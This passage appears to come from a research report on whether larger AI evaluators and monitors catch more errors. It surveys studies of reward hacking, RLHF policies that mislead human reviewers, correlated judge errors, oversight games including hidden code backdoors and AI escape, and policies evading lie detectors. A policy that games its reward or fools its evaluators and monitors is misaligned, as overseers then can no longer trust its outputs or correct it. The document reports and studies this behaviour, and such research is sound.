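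The policy trained against the Qwen model reached a perfect score within 100 steps, but its accuracy was zero. It had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and this sentence has none because it contains no mathematics. Almost the same empty response fooled the large judges. The Qwen model had seemed to resist general exploits when the researchers attacked it with strings. They did not train a policy against the 7B Skywork model, so its resistance to strings could be misleading in the same way.

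## Testing whether people and other models notice the errors

Finding out how many of an evaluator's errors a reviewer would catch takes a separate experiment.

### A direct test

The online shop could take evaluators of several sizes from one model family, trained on the same data, and run them on replies that the shop can check against its orders and returns policy. For each evaluator, the shop would mix the wrong replies that the evaluator approved with correct ones. Reviewers would then have two minutes to decide whether to send each reply, without knowing which evaluator had approved it. The miss rate is the share of wrong replies they would send.

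Without the correct replies, reviewers who reject everything would appear to miss no errors. Reviewers must have the same time limit for every evaluator, because they find more errors when they have longer to look.

Different evaluators will approve many of the same wrong replies, so the most informative comparison is between those that only the small evaluator approved and those that both approved. If reviewers easily spot the errors in the first group but not in the second, the larger evaluator has mostly removed errors that people would have caught anyway.

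To distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 30% at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), the test needs about 290 wrong replies per evaluator. If an evaluator wrongly approves 2% of replies, the shop would have to check almost 15,000 replies to find that many.

No published study appears to have run this test on evaluators of different sizes. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people an image classifier's errors, but used only one network. *EduPanel* (2026) comes closer, with a judge that rates teaching videos. Experts reviewed the judge's ratings after the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of all the planted errors and 51% of the planted false positives. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings.

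The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17% of cases where the judge was right. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing errors and acting on them in a judge that a company used to monitor customer transactions. The judge often mentioned a defect in its written comments, but its scoring rubric had no category for the defect, so the system did not report a failure.

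### People reviewing a policy's answers

Two studies from 2024 are usually cited as evidence that people miss more errors as models improve. Both varied the model that wrote the answers, not the evaluator, so they apply to evaluators only by analogy.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a policy more convincing when it is wrong. One 7B policy answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against either a reward model built for the task or a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. Another 7B policy wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests people tend to write.

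The team hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the policies' outputs. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

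| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the policy's invented evidence was more believable and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. The reading task was also near the limit of the reviewers' ability. Even before the policy was trained, they misjudged 41% to 43% of answers, and they would have misjudged 50% by guessing.

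Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that a better training signal can leave errors that are easier to notice. However, true correctness is a perfect signal, which is very different from a somewhat larger reward model.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the setup produced much of the effect. The reward models did not receive the passages the questions were about, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question.

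Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer base model. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they used the newer model with shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking still did not appear. The shortened passages explain why the original policy failed to learn, but only partly explain why it became misleading. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers.

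*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team says that many developers have to shorten texts, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their claim that the effect was unintended.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training leads people to approve more wrong answers, but it does not challenge the finding that people approved more of these policies' wrong answers. For a developer, the experiment mainly shows the danger of using an evaluator that lacks the information needed to check an answer, which adding parameters would not supply.

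*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released from 2020 to 2023. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing text. The team classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and replies that did not address the question. Larger models gave more correct answers but not fewer incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions.

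In a separate experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On other questions, their judgments were reliable at almost no level of difficulty. They also did not reject answers to hard questions more often, even though the models made more errors on them.

This does not show that larger models' errors are harder to notice, because Zhou and colleagues broke down the reviewers' mistakes by question difficulty, not model size. Most reviewers were not experts, and the study left out models with advanced reasoning or access to tools. The study does suggest checking whether larger evaluators that can answer "tie" or "unsure" do so less often than smaller ones. If they do, some doubtful cases that would have gone to a person will receive a confident verdict instead.

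Human judgments are also an imperfect standard for counting missed errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful and judged 8 of them failures. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automated reviewer raised many false alarms. In related work, ten clinicians often disagreed about which of a judge's warnings were genuine.

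### When the evaluator and the reviewer share errors

Many developers use a second model as the reviewer. Suppose the shop does this, and a member of staff looks only at cases where the two models disagree. At first, the evaluator and the reviewer are each wrong on 20% of cases, independently. After the shop upgrades both, each is wrong on only 10% of cases, but they are both right or both wrong on 94%.

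| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 87% |
| Only one wrong | 32% | 6% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 7% |
| Evaluator's errors that the reviewer misses | 20% | 70% |

The evaluator makes half as many errors, but undetected errors rise from 4% to 7% of cases. The shop would probably notice only improvements, because the models agree more often and staff have far fewer disputes to settle.

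If two models each err at rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, then both err on

p² + ρp(1 − p)

of cases. In the example, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.67. Any rise above 0.33 would have been enough to increase undetected errors. But real judges rarely start out independent. If the correlation had been 0.2 before the upgrade, both models would already have erred on 7.2% of cases, and the correlation would have had to rise above 0.69 to make matters worse. The example is therefore possible, but it takes a large change in how much the models' errors overlap.

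### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues studied this in February 2025 with a measure they call κp. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the figure for two independent models that are equally good. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has m options, it is

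ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1).

A κp of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike some simpler measures, κp counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong options. In the shop's upgraded system, treating right and wrong as the two options gives a chance agreement of 0.82, so κp is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.67.

The team calculated κp for 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

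*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend in a larger set of 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company and models of similar size also shared more mistakes, so a reviewer about the same size as the evaluator may be a poor choice.

The models in both studies answered questions instead of judging answers, but Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team accounted for accuracy. Three model families had judges of more than one size, and in two of them the larger judge showed less of this bias. The partial correlation between similarity and marks fell from 0.60 to 0.42 between the 7B and 72B Qwen2.5 judges, and from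 0.65 to 0.45 between the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 judges. It was 0.65 for both Gemma judges. Larger judges may therefore share more errors with other strong models but be less affected by similarity when they mark answers.

The real data closest to the shop's example come from Hossain and colleagues, who compared five small open-weight judges with three frontier ones (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Their two tests used pairs of answers from RewardBench 2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated by applying the formula above to their averages.

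| Test and judges | Error rate | Error correlation | Both of two judges wrong | Errors the second judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, open-weight | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 47% |
| RewardBench 2, frontier | 8% | 0.56 | 5% | 60% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, open-weight | 35% | 0.29 | 19% | 54% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, frontier | 29% | 0.60 | 21% | 72% |

On both tests, frontier judges catch a smaller share of each other's errors than open-weight judges do. On RewardBench 2, the frontier judges make so many fewer errors that undetected errors still fall by more than two thirds. On the safety data, they are only slightly more accurate, and undetected errors rise slightly, though with only 300 pairs the rise could easily be chance. The frontier judges also differ from the open-weight ones in much more than size.

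### Shared errors or wrong labels?

Wrong labels can make accurate judges appear to share errors. Suppose two judges each err on 4% of pairs, independently, and 4% of the labels are wrong. When a label is wrong, both judges will usually disagree with it, and the test will count this as a shared error. Each judge will appear to be wrong on 7.7% of pairs, with an error correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors are unrelated. Wrong labels could therefore produce most of the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for judges with an error rate of 8%.

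Label errors matter much less for weak judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber the bad labels. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation among their open-weight judges hardly changed. That result is weak evidence about the frontier judges. Part of the apparent trend towards shared errors could therefore come from better judges being marked wrong on the same mislabeled examples.

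Disputed marking conventions can have the same effect. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of the decision model Jev, even when told not to read criteria too literally, as Jev was suspected of doing. They suggest several possible causes, including conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down. If that is the cause, the models misinterpret the raters' instructions in the same way, and the developer could fix this by stating the conventions.

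### More reviewers or different ones

Adding reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The gold standard was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

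Human annotators' errors overlapped less than the models' did. On Kohli's three datasets, the same calculation gave 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes for people and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. A person who is less accurate than a model may still be a useful reviewer, because their mistakes fall on different cases.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Voting ignores a lone dissenting answer that could help detect an error. Having a person review every disagreement would catch far more errors but require many more checks.

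Choosing a reviewer from another provider sometimes helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But among the frontier judges tested by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models, so changing provider did not help.

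A difference in ability mattered more. On RewardBench 2, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. When the formula for two judges is extended to unequal error rates, it predicts that an open-weight reviewer would miss about 43% of a frontier judge's errors, compared with about 50% for a second frontier judge. But the open-weight reviewer would also wrongly dispute about 29% of all verdicts, compared with 5% or 6% for the frontier reviewer, so it is a good choice only if someone has time to settle those disputes.

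In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 planted errors in programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A smaller model from another company was no better than the model that wrote the material.

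### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model reviewing its own work is the extreme case of shared errors. Larger judges choose their own answers more often, which could be because they are biased or because their answers are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements of self-preference mixed up the two.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Better problem-solvers were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct about 97% of the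 time.

The same judge still preferred its own maths answer 86% of the time in the few cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right. Smaller judges generally did so less often. This resembles the shop's example, where errors are fewer but harder to correct.

Question difficulty could also explain why a strong model prefers its own wrong answers. Such a model gets mostly hard questions wrong, and on those it may find the wrong answer convincing no matter who wrote it. To test this, researchers could show the same pairs of answers to an equally strong judge that wrote neither. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, and that long reasoning reduced it most. They did not test whether the improvement holds when a policy trains against the judge.

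Model reviewers can still catch errors, including their own. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to difficult maths problems. All three agreed with human markers more often than they would have by approving every step, so they flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. But *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that model reviewers were less likely to reject wrong answers when a stronger model had written them, partly because those answers contained fewer obvious slips such as self-contradictions.

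### What data would settle the question

To test whether larger evaluators make more undetected errors, researchers need every model's verdict on every case, so they can count how often the evaluator and the reviewer are both wrong. They should compare evaluators of different sizes from one model family while keeping the reviewers the same, then repeat the comparison with reviewers that also increase in size. In the shop's example, both models improved at once, so it would not be clear which change caused the harm.

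The test cases should have checkable answers, and people should recheck the label wherever all the models appear to be wrong. Some of the answers being judged should come from policies trained against each evaluator, since training can make a rare shared error common. The comparison should include human reviewers because they may catch errors that models miss. For example, two strong judges misjudged refusals that a person reading them would have judged correctly.

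If the share of cases on which both are wrong rises as evaluators grow, then what the shop example describes is happening in practice. Distinguishing a 4% share from a 7% share takes roughly 900 cases at each evaluator size. Existing benchmarks could supply that many, and the main cost would be the human reviews.

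## Choosing an evaluator for a policy stronger than it

A developer who adopts a larger evaluator has often just adopted a larger policy too. The larger evaluator may catch more of the old policy's errors but still fall behind the new one, if the new policy gains more from its extra ability than the evaluator does.

### Does the policy outgrow its evaluator?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Language models of varying ability played both roles, and each model received two Elo ratings, one per role. Elo ratings come from chess. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

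1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The team then compared these ratings with general ability, measured by the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model could play at all, then rise linearly, then level off once extra ability no longer helped. The slopes of the rising parts show which side gains more as models improve. If a Guard gains m points in the game for each point of general ability and a Houdini gains k, making both models x points more capable changes the Guard's lead by (m − k) × x.

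| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from ability | Guard's estimated success, 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading a debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

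Guards gain more in three games but still do badly in all four because the last two columns measure different situations. The slopes describe what happens when both sides improve together, while the success rates describe a Guard that stays 400 points of general ability behind. A developer who upgrades the evaluator along with the policy may therefore keep up, while one who still uses last year's evaluator probably won't. The figure for Debate is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that guesses is right half the time.

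In Backdoor Code, the one game in which the Houdinis gained more, stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no better at deceiving the Guard than the working backdoors from weaker models.

All of this comes from simplified games in which Engels and colleagues prompted models to deceive. The judges in the Debate game are the closest to learned evaluators, and on one of its four question sets neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability.

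A developer could also bridge a large gap with a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Every link has to succeed, so the success probabilities multiply. Chains help a lot only when checking is much easier than cheating. Suppose an evaluator overseeing the target policy directly would catch it only 15% of the time, and each point of general ability adds one point to either role's rating. If an evaluator has a 700-point advantage over a policy of equal ability, the team's formula gives a 58% chance of success with two links and 76% with six. If the advantage is only 200 points, the best chain has two links and succeeds 18% of the time.

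### Reading the policy's internal state

An evaluator may keep up with a stronger policy more easily if it can use the policy's internal state. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* with a lie detector, a linear classifier applied to the activations in a model's middle layer.

Each prompt in their main dataset came with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, and the detector checked both. Any answer it flagged went to an expensive labeller who recognises lies, and the rest went to a cheap labeller who falls for them. The team simulated the labellers with fixed scores of 2 for a lie that passed the detector, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that the detector caught. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lie that passed had a 73% chance of being preferred to the truthful answer, and a caught lie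 had a 12% chance. The team trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a policy against the reward model.

With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelled data, undetected deception fell from 34% of the policy's answers at 1B parameters to 14% at 405B. Both rates are for answers the policy wrote after training, checked with the same detector setting in every run.

The trend was weaker when the detector caught fewer lies. For Llama models, it was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and for Qwen models, there was no significant trend at 70% or below.

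The policy, the reward model and the detector all grew together, so the result is weak evidence about enlarging the evaluator alone. With detectors that caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were more likely to score an undetected lie above an honest answer. This is direct evidence that larger evaluators can learn a labeller's mistakes more exactly, although the labeller was simulated. The final policies still became more honest with scale, partly because the larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began. A developer who enlarged only the reward model would not get that benefit.

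When the detector's training data differed from the policy's, it still missed few lies but raised many more false alarms. In the Qwen models, detectors trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. In another test, the detector was trained on frontier models' answers and, at its stricter settings, flagged more than half of an 8B model's truthful answers.

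False alarms cost money because staff have to review them. Suppose the online shop's assistant writes 10,000 replies, 500 of which are lies, and the detector catches 450. If it also flags 3% of the truthful replies, staff have 735 replies to review. If it flags 30%, they have 3,300. The developer would quickly notice such a high false-alarm rate from the cost of review. A cheaper version of the method simply rejects every flagged answer, and it let through about as many lies as the original.

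### Scoring answers without judging them

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid asking a weak model for a verdict at all. In their method, peer prediction, several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much smaller model, the "expert", estimates how likely it is that model B gave its particular answer, first without help and then after reading model A's answer. Model A earns

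log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer),

and its total comes from many such pairings. Honest, informative answers should help the expert predict what others say.

In the shop, the question might be whether a customer can return shoes after 35 days. Another assistant has answered "No, the limit is 30 days", and the small expert gives that answer a 20% chance. The expert raises the chance to 60% after reading a reply that explains the returns policy, so the author of that reply scores log 3, or about 1.1. The expert might lower the chance to 10% after reading a reply that invents a 90-day limit, and the author of that reply would score about -0.7.

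Qiu and colleagues report that ordinary model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, including when the models differed in size by a factor of more than 100. In a training test, a 0.135B-parameter expert supplied the reward for an 8B model that the researchers had first fine-tuned to deceive. The 8B model recovered most of its lost truthfulness and did better than when it trained on verdicts from a 7B judge. The gap may help because a weak expert can't guess the answers itself, so it has more to learn from a good answer.

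The method rewards honest answers even when they are wrong. If every assistant in the group mistakenly believes that the limit is 90 days, the reply "90 days" predicts the others' replies well and scores highly. This is a serious limitation because strong models share many mistakes.

The proof behind the method also shows only that when all the models start from the same beliefs, none gains by lying while the rest are honest. It does not show that training will make them all honest. If their beliefs differ, the proof requires a large pool. For modest differences (a value of 1 for the relevant constant), with four possible answers, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 720 answering models and as many experts. The training test worked with four copies of one model, so the required pool is probably much larger than practice demands, but the guarantee does not cover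 that test.

### Larger policies against a fixed reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the reward fixed and varied the policy's size from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The policies answered questions about pictures, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

One reward checked only the reply's form and favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A third added a keyword check for whether the reply mentioned what was in the picture. The table shows how many replies a 235B model, used as the gold standard, classed as reward hacking.

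| Policy | Form only | With reference answer | With reference answer and picture keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies exploited every reward less. But a 4B policy with the better reward hacked less than a 32B policy with the worst one, so improving the reward reduced hacking more than making the policy eight times larger. At 32B, training on the worst reward still made 54.9% of replies worse than before reinforcement learning, and counting only blatant hacking would have missed most of that damage.

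The picture check made things worse at every size, because a policy could pass it by naming objects without looking at them properly. On a separate chart task, adding a similar check run by a capable model lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a weak evaluator is harmless.

These results suggest that a stronger policy often has less need to exploit flaws in the reward, because it can earn the reward by doing the task as intended. But the rewards were mostly simple rules, and the gold standard came from the same model family as the policies, so the results don't show that large policies are safe to train against weak evaluators.

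### What else the budget could buy

A developer who can afford a larger evaluator could spend the money on something else. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and the last column gives the sign of failure to look for.

| Purchase | Error rate | Severity | Detectability | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger evaluator | Usually falls | Uneven | No clear gain | Good test scores, but it accepts blank or absurd replies |
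| More comparisons of the same kind | Falls | Little change | Little change | Agreement with raters rises, accuracy on checkable cases does not |
| Ensemble of evaluators | Falls somewhat | Removes errors that only one member makes | Disagreement marks doubtful cases | Members agree while replies drift in length or format |
| Fresh labels and retraining | Falls on the policy's current replies | Corrects exploits that people recognise | Improves if people read the replies | The same exploit returns in a new form |
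| Judge trained with the policy | Falls on the policy's current replies | Breaks up repetitive exploits | May get worse | The judge can't tell real from generated, and the facts are wrong |

More preference data is the simplest alternative, and Bai and colleagues estimate that it helps more than a proportional increase in parameters. But with more labels from the same raters, the evaluator also learns the raters' shared mistakes more firmly.

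#### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several evaluators, in the hope that they make different errors. Suppose five evaluators score a reply that promises an undeserved refund, and one gives it 3 while the other four give it −1. The average is −0.2 and the median is −1, so the reply probably loses to other replies. If all five give it 3, combining the scores doesn't correct the error.

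In *Helping or Herding?*, an early large test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. The team then compared single reward models with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, and with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

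The 3B reward models chose among draft summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with one that did not. The ensemble with shared pretraining is cheaper, but it improved on the single model by less than half as much as the more diverse ensemble did. The larger reward model served as the gold standard, so the study doesn't show whether one bigger evaluator would have been a better use of the money than five small ones.

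Reinforcement learning exposed errors that all the ensemble members shared. A policy trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length. A policy rewarded for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but a policy can move to unfamiliar answers that every member misjudges in the same direction.

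The team also found more reward hacking when their gold standard was a separate language model that had not learned from the same preference data than when it was the larger reward model. A developer checking an ensemble should therefore use a reviewer with different training data and also track simple statistics such as length and format.

#### Fresh labels

Labels on the current policy's answers are more useful for retraining an evaluator than labels on old answers, because they cover the evaluator errors that the policy has just started to exploit. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that fragile evaluators benefit most from retraining on these labels.

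A developer can also discard what the policy learned from those errors. The policy first trains against the evaluator, and people label its answers. The developer uses the labels to correct the evaluator, then returns the policy to its earlier state and trains it again. The shop's assistant would not keep a habit of promising refunds, because the developer discards the version that learned it. If each exploratory run is as long as the one the developer keeps, this at least doubles the computation needed to train the policy.

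Fresh labels make the evaluator's errors less severe only where people recognise the exploit. Labellers would catch refusals of ordinary requests at once, but they might reward a well-argued wrong answer, and then each round of labelling would make the problem worse.

#### A judge that learns alongside the policy

The evaluator can also keep learning without new labels. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to distinguish a set of good answers from the policy's answers. The policy's reward was the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the good set. As the policy improved, the judge trained on the policy's latest answers.

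This setup discourages repetition. Suppose the judge sees equal numbers of real and generated answers, and one kind of answer makes up 10% of the real ones and 40% of the generated ones. An ideal judge would give an answer of that kind a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, probability of being real. If the policy used that kind even more, this probability would fall further, and so would the policy's reward for each such answer.

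On the team's first three tasks, a program could check whether an answer was correct. For policies trained with a judge, the team used this program only to measure the results. The table compares policies trained with judges of two sizes to a policy trained with rewards from the program.

| Task | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Program's check as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
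| Number puzzles in code | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

Larger judges clearly provided a better reward. On the number puzzles, training with the smaller judges stalled or made the policy worse. Policies trained with a judge were trained for longer than those trained with the program's check, so their small leads on the first two tasks mean little. The lead of almost 14 points on chemical formulas is harder to dismiss. The team suggests it arose because the judge could score some wrong answers above others, while the program gave them all the same score, so the policy learned nothing when every attempt failed. Some tasks needed a judge much larger than the policy, which makes the results less encouraging for oversight of a stronger policy than they look.

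Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write abstracts of biomedical papers. Against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a 14B judge that kept learning, the policy wrote about the right field and kept its variety of topics. The two judges were different models and gave different kinds of reward, so continued learning may not explain the whole difference.

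In the last experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals from their titles alone. Biomedical experts who compared these with the real abstracts mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Before the policy was trained, they made this mistake 44% of the time. Five language models made it less often, 35% of the time on average.

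The later abstracts supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, although the policy had no findings to report. The judge rewarded abstracts that resembled real proposals, which contain such findings. In the shop, an assistant trained this way on the best employees' replies might write "I have checked your order" without checking it. Joint training can therefore remove crude exploits but leave errors that are harder for people to detect.

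The usual warning signs are also ambiguous. In the multiplication task, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% because the policy's answers had become correct, but it would also have fallen if the policy had learned to write false answers that matched good ones in everything except the facts. Training can also be unstable. In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, and the team kept old abstracts in the training data so that the judge would keep detecting the policy's earlier tricks.

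### Does the evaluator have to be robust?

All these measures assume that an exploitable evaluator is a problem worth fixing, and researchers disagree about that. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), FAR.AI argued that it is a central problem. Most proposals for aligning an AI system rely on helper systems to train or supervise it. Superhuman Go programs and general language models have turned out to be easy to exploit, although many researchers had assumed that helpers would become robust as they became more capable. If robustness keeps lagging behind ordinary performance, a capable policy could exploit its helpers and the proposals would fail.

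The opposing view is that only the final policy has to be good. Although some input will fool any reward model, developers never optimise against one without limit. Each batch of human labels allows a little more optimisation, and the next batch corrects the errors the policy exploited. On this view, a fragile evaluator wastes labels but doesn't make the final policy dangerous, and developers already have a commercial reason to reduce the waste.

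The two sides disagree partly about whether labelling can keep pace with training. If training mostly brings out abilities the policy already has, it needs few steps and people can keep up. Teaching a policy to do something better than any human example could take far more steps, and the policy may find errors faster than people can label them. The two sides also disagree about whether later training would erase a habit formed when an error was rewarded, or teach the policy to hide it better. No experiment described so far settles this.

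For training, the evidence supports the opposing view, provided that the final check on the policy doesn't share the evaluator's weaknesses. A developer can discard the evaluator after training, and retraining does reduce overoptimisation. The evaluator also only needs to be right about the answers that the policy is likely to try. But somebody still has to establish that the final policy is good, and that check can fail too. The policy that learned to cite invented rules looked excellent to two strong judges, and Zhou's 4B policy became more convincing to judges several times its size.

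The argument fails for monitoring. The shop uses a monitor because the assistant might not be good enough on its own, so it can't assume a good policy. Later training also can't undo a harmful reply that a customer has already received. Suppose a monitor stops 99% of a customer's attempts to get an undeserved refund. If the attempts are independent, a customer who makes 20 has an 18% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 100 has a 63% chance. Once a trick works, other customers can copy it. Adversarial training is most worthwhile here because it makes known attacks much less likely to succeed.

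A monitor's one advantage is that the policy has not trained against it. The developer loses that advantage by using the monitor's verdicts as a reward, which is very tempting because every blocked reply looks like a free label. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their lie detector only to decide who labelled an answer, because other researchers had found that policies can learn to evade a detector that penalises them directly.

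### A short decision procedure

A developer who has to choose an evaluator for a stronger policy could work through these steps.

1. **Decide what the evaluator is for.** If it will train the policy, reserve part of the budget for an independent final check. If it will monitor replies, spend on resistance to attack and keep its verdicts out of training.
2. **Test growth on both sides.** Run a small and a large evaluator from one family on answers from the current policy and from a stronger one. If the stronger policy adds more undetected errors than the larger evaluator removes, size alone will not be enough.
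3. **Look for cheap failures.** Give the evaluator blank replies and fluent nonsense. Then have the policy write a few thousand drafts, and read the ones that score highest.
4. **Match the purchase to the errors.** Random mistakes call for more data or a larger model, and errors that differ between evaluators call for an ensemble. If the policy keeps finding new exploits, buy fresh labels. If the evaluator lacks the facts, give it access to them. The shop's evaluator can't check a return date without the order records, however large it is.
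5. **Keep a set of human reviews that nothing trains on.** If reviewers who would recognise a severe error find none in 3,000 random replies, its rate is probably below 0.1%.
6. **Plant known errors among those replies.** If the reviewers miss them, a clean result means little.

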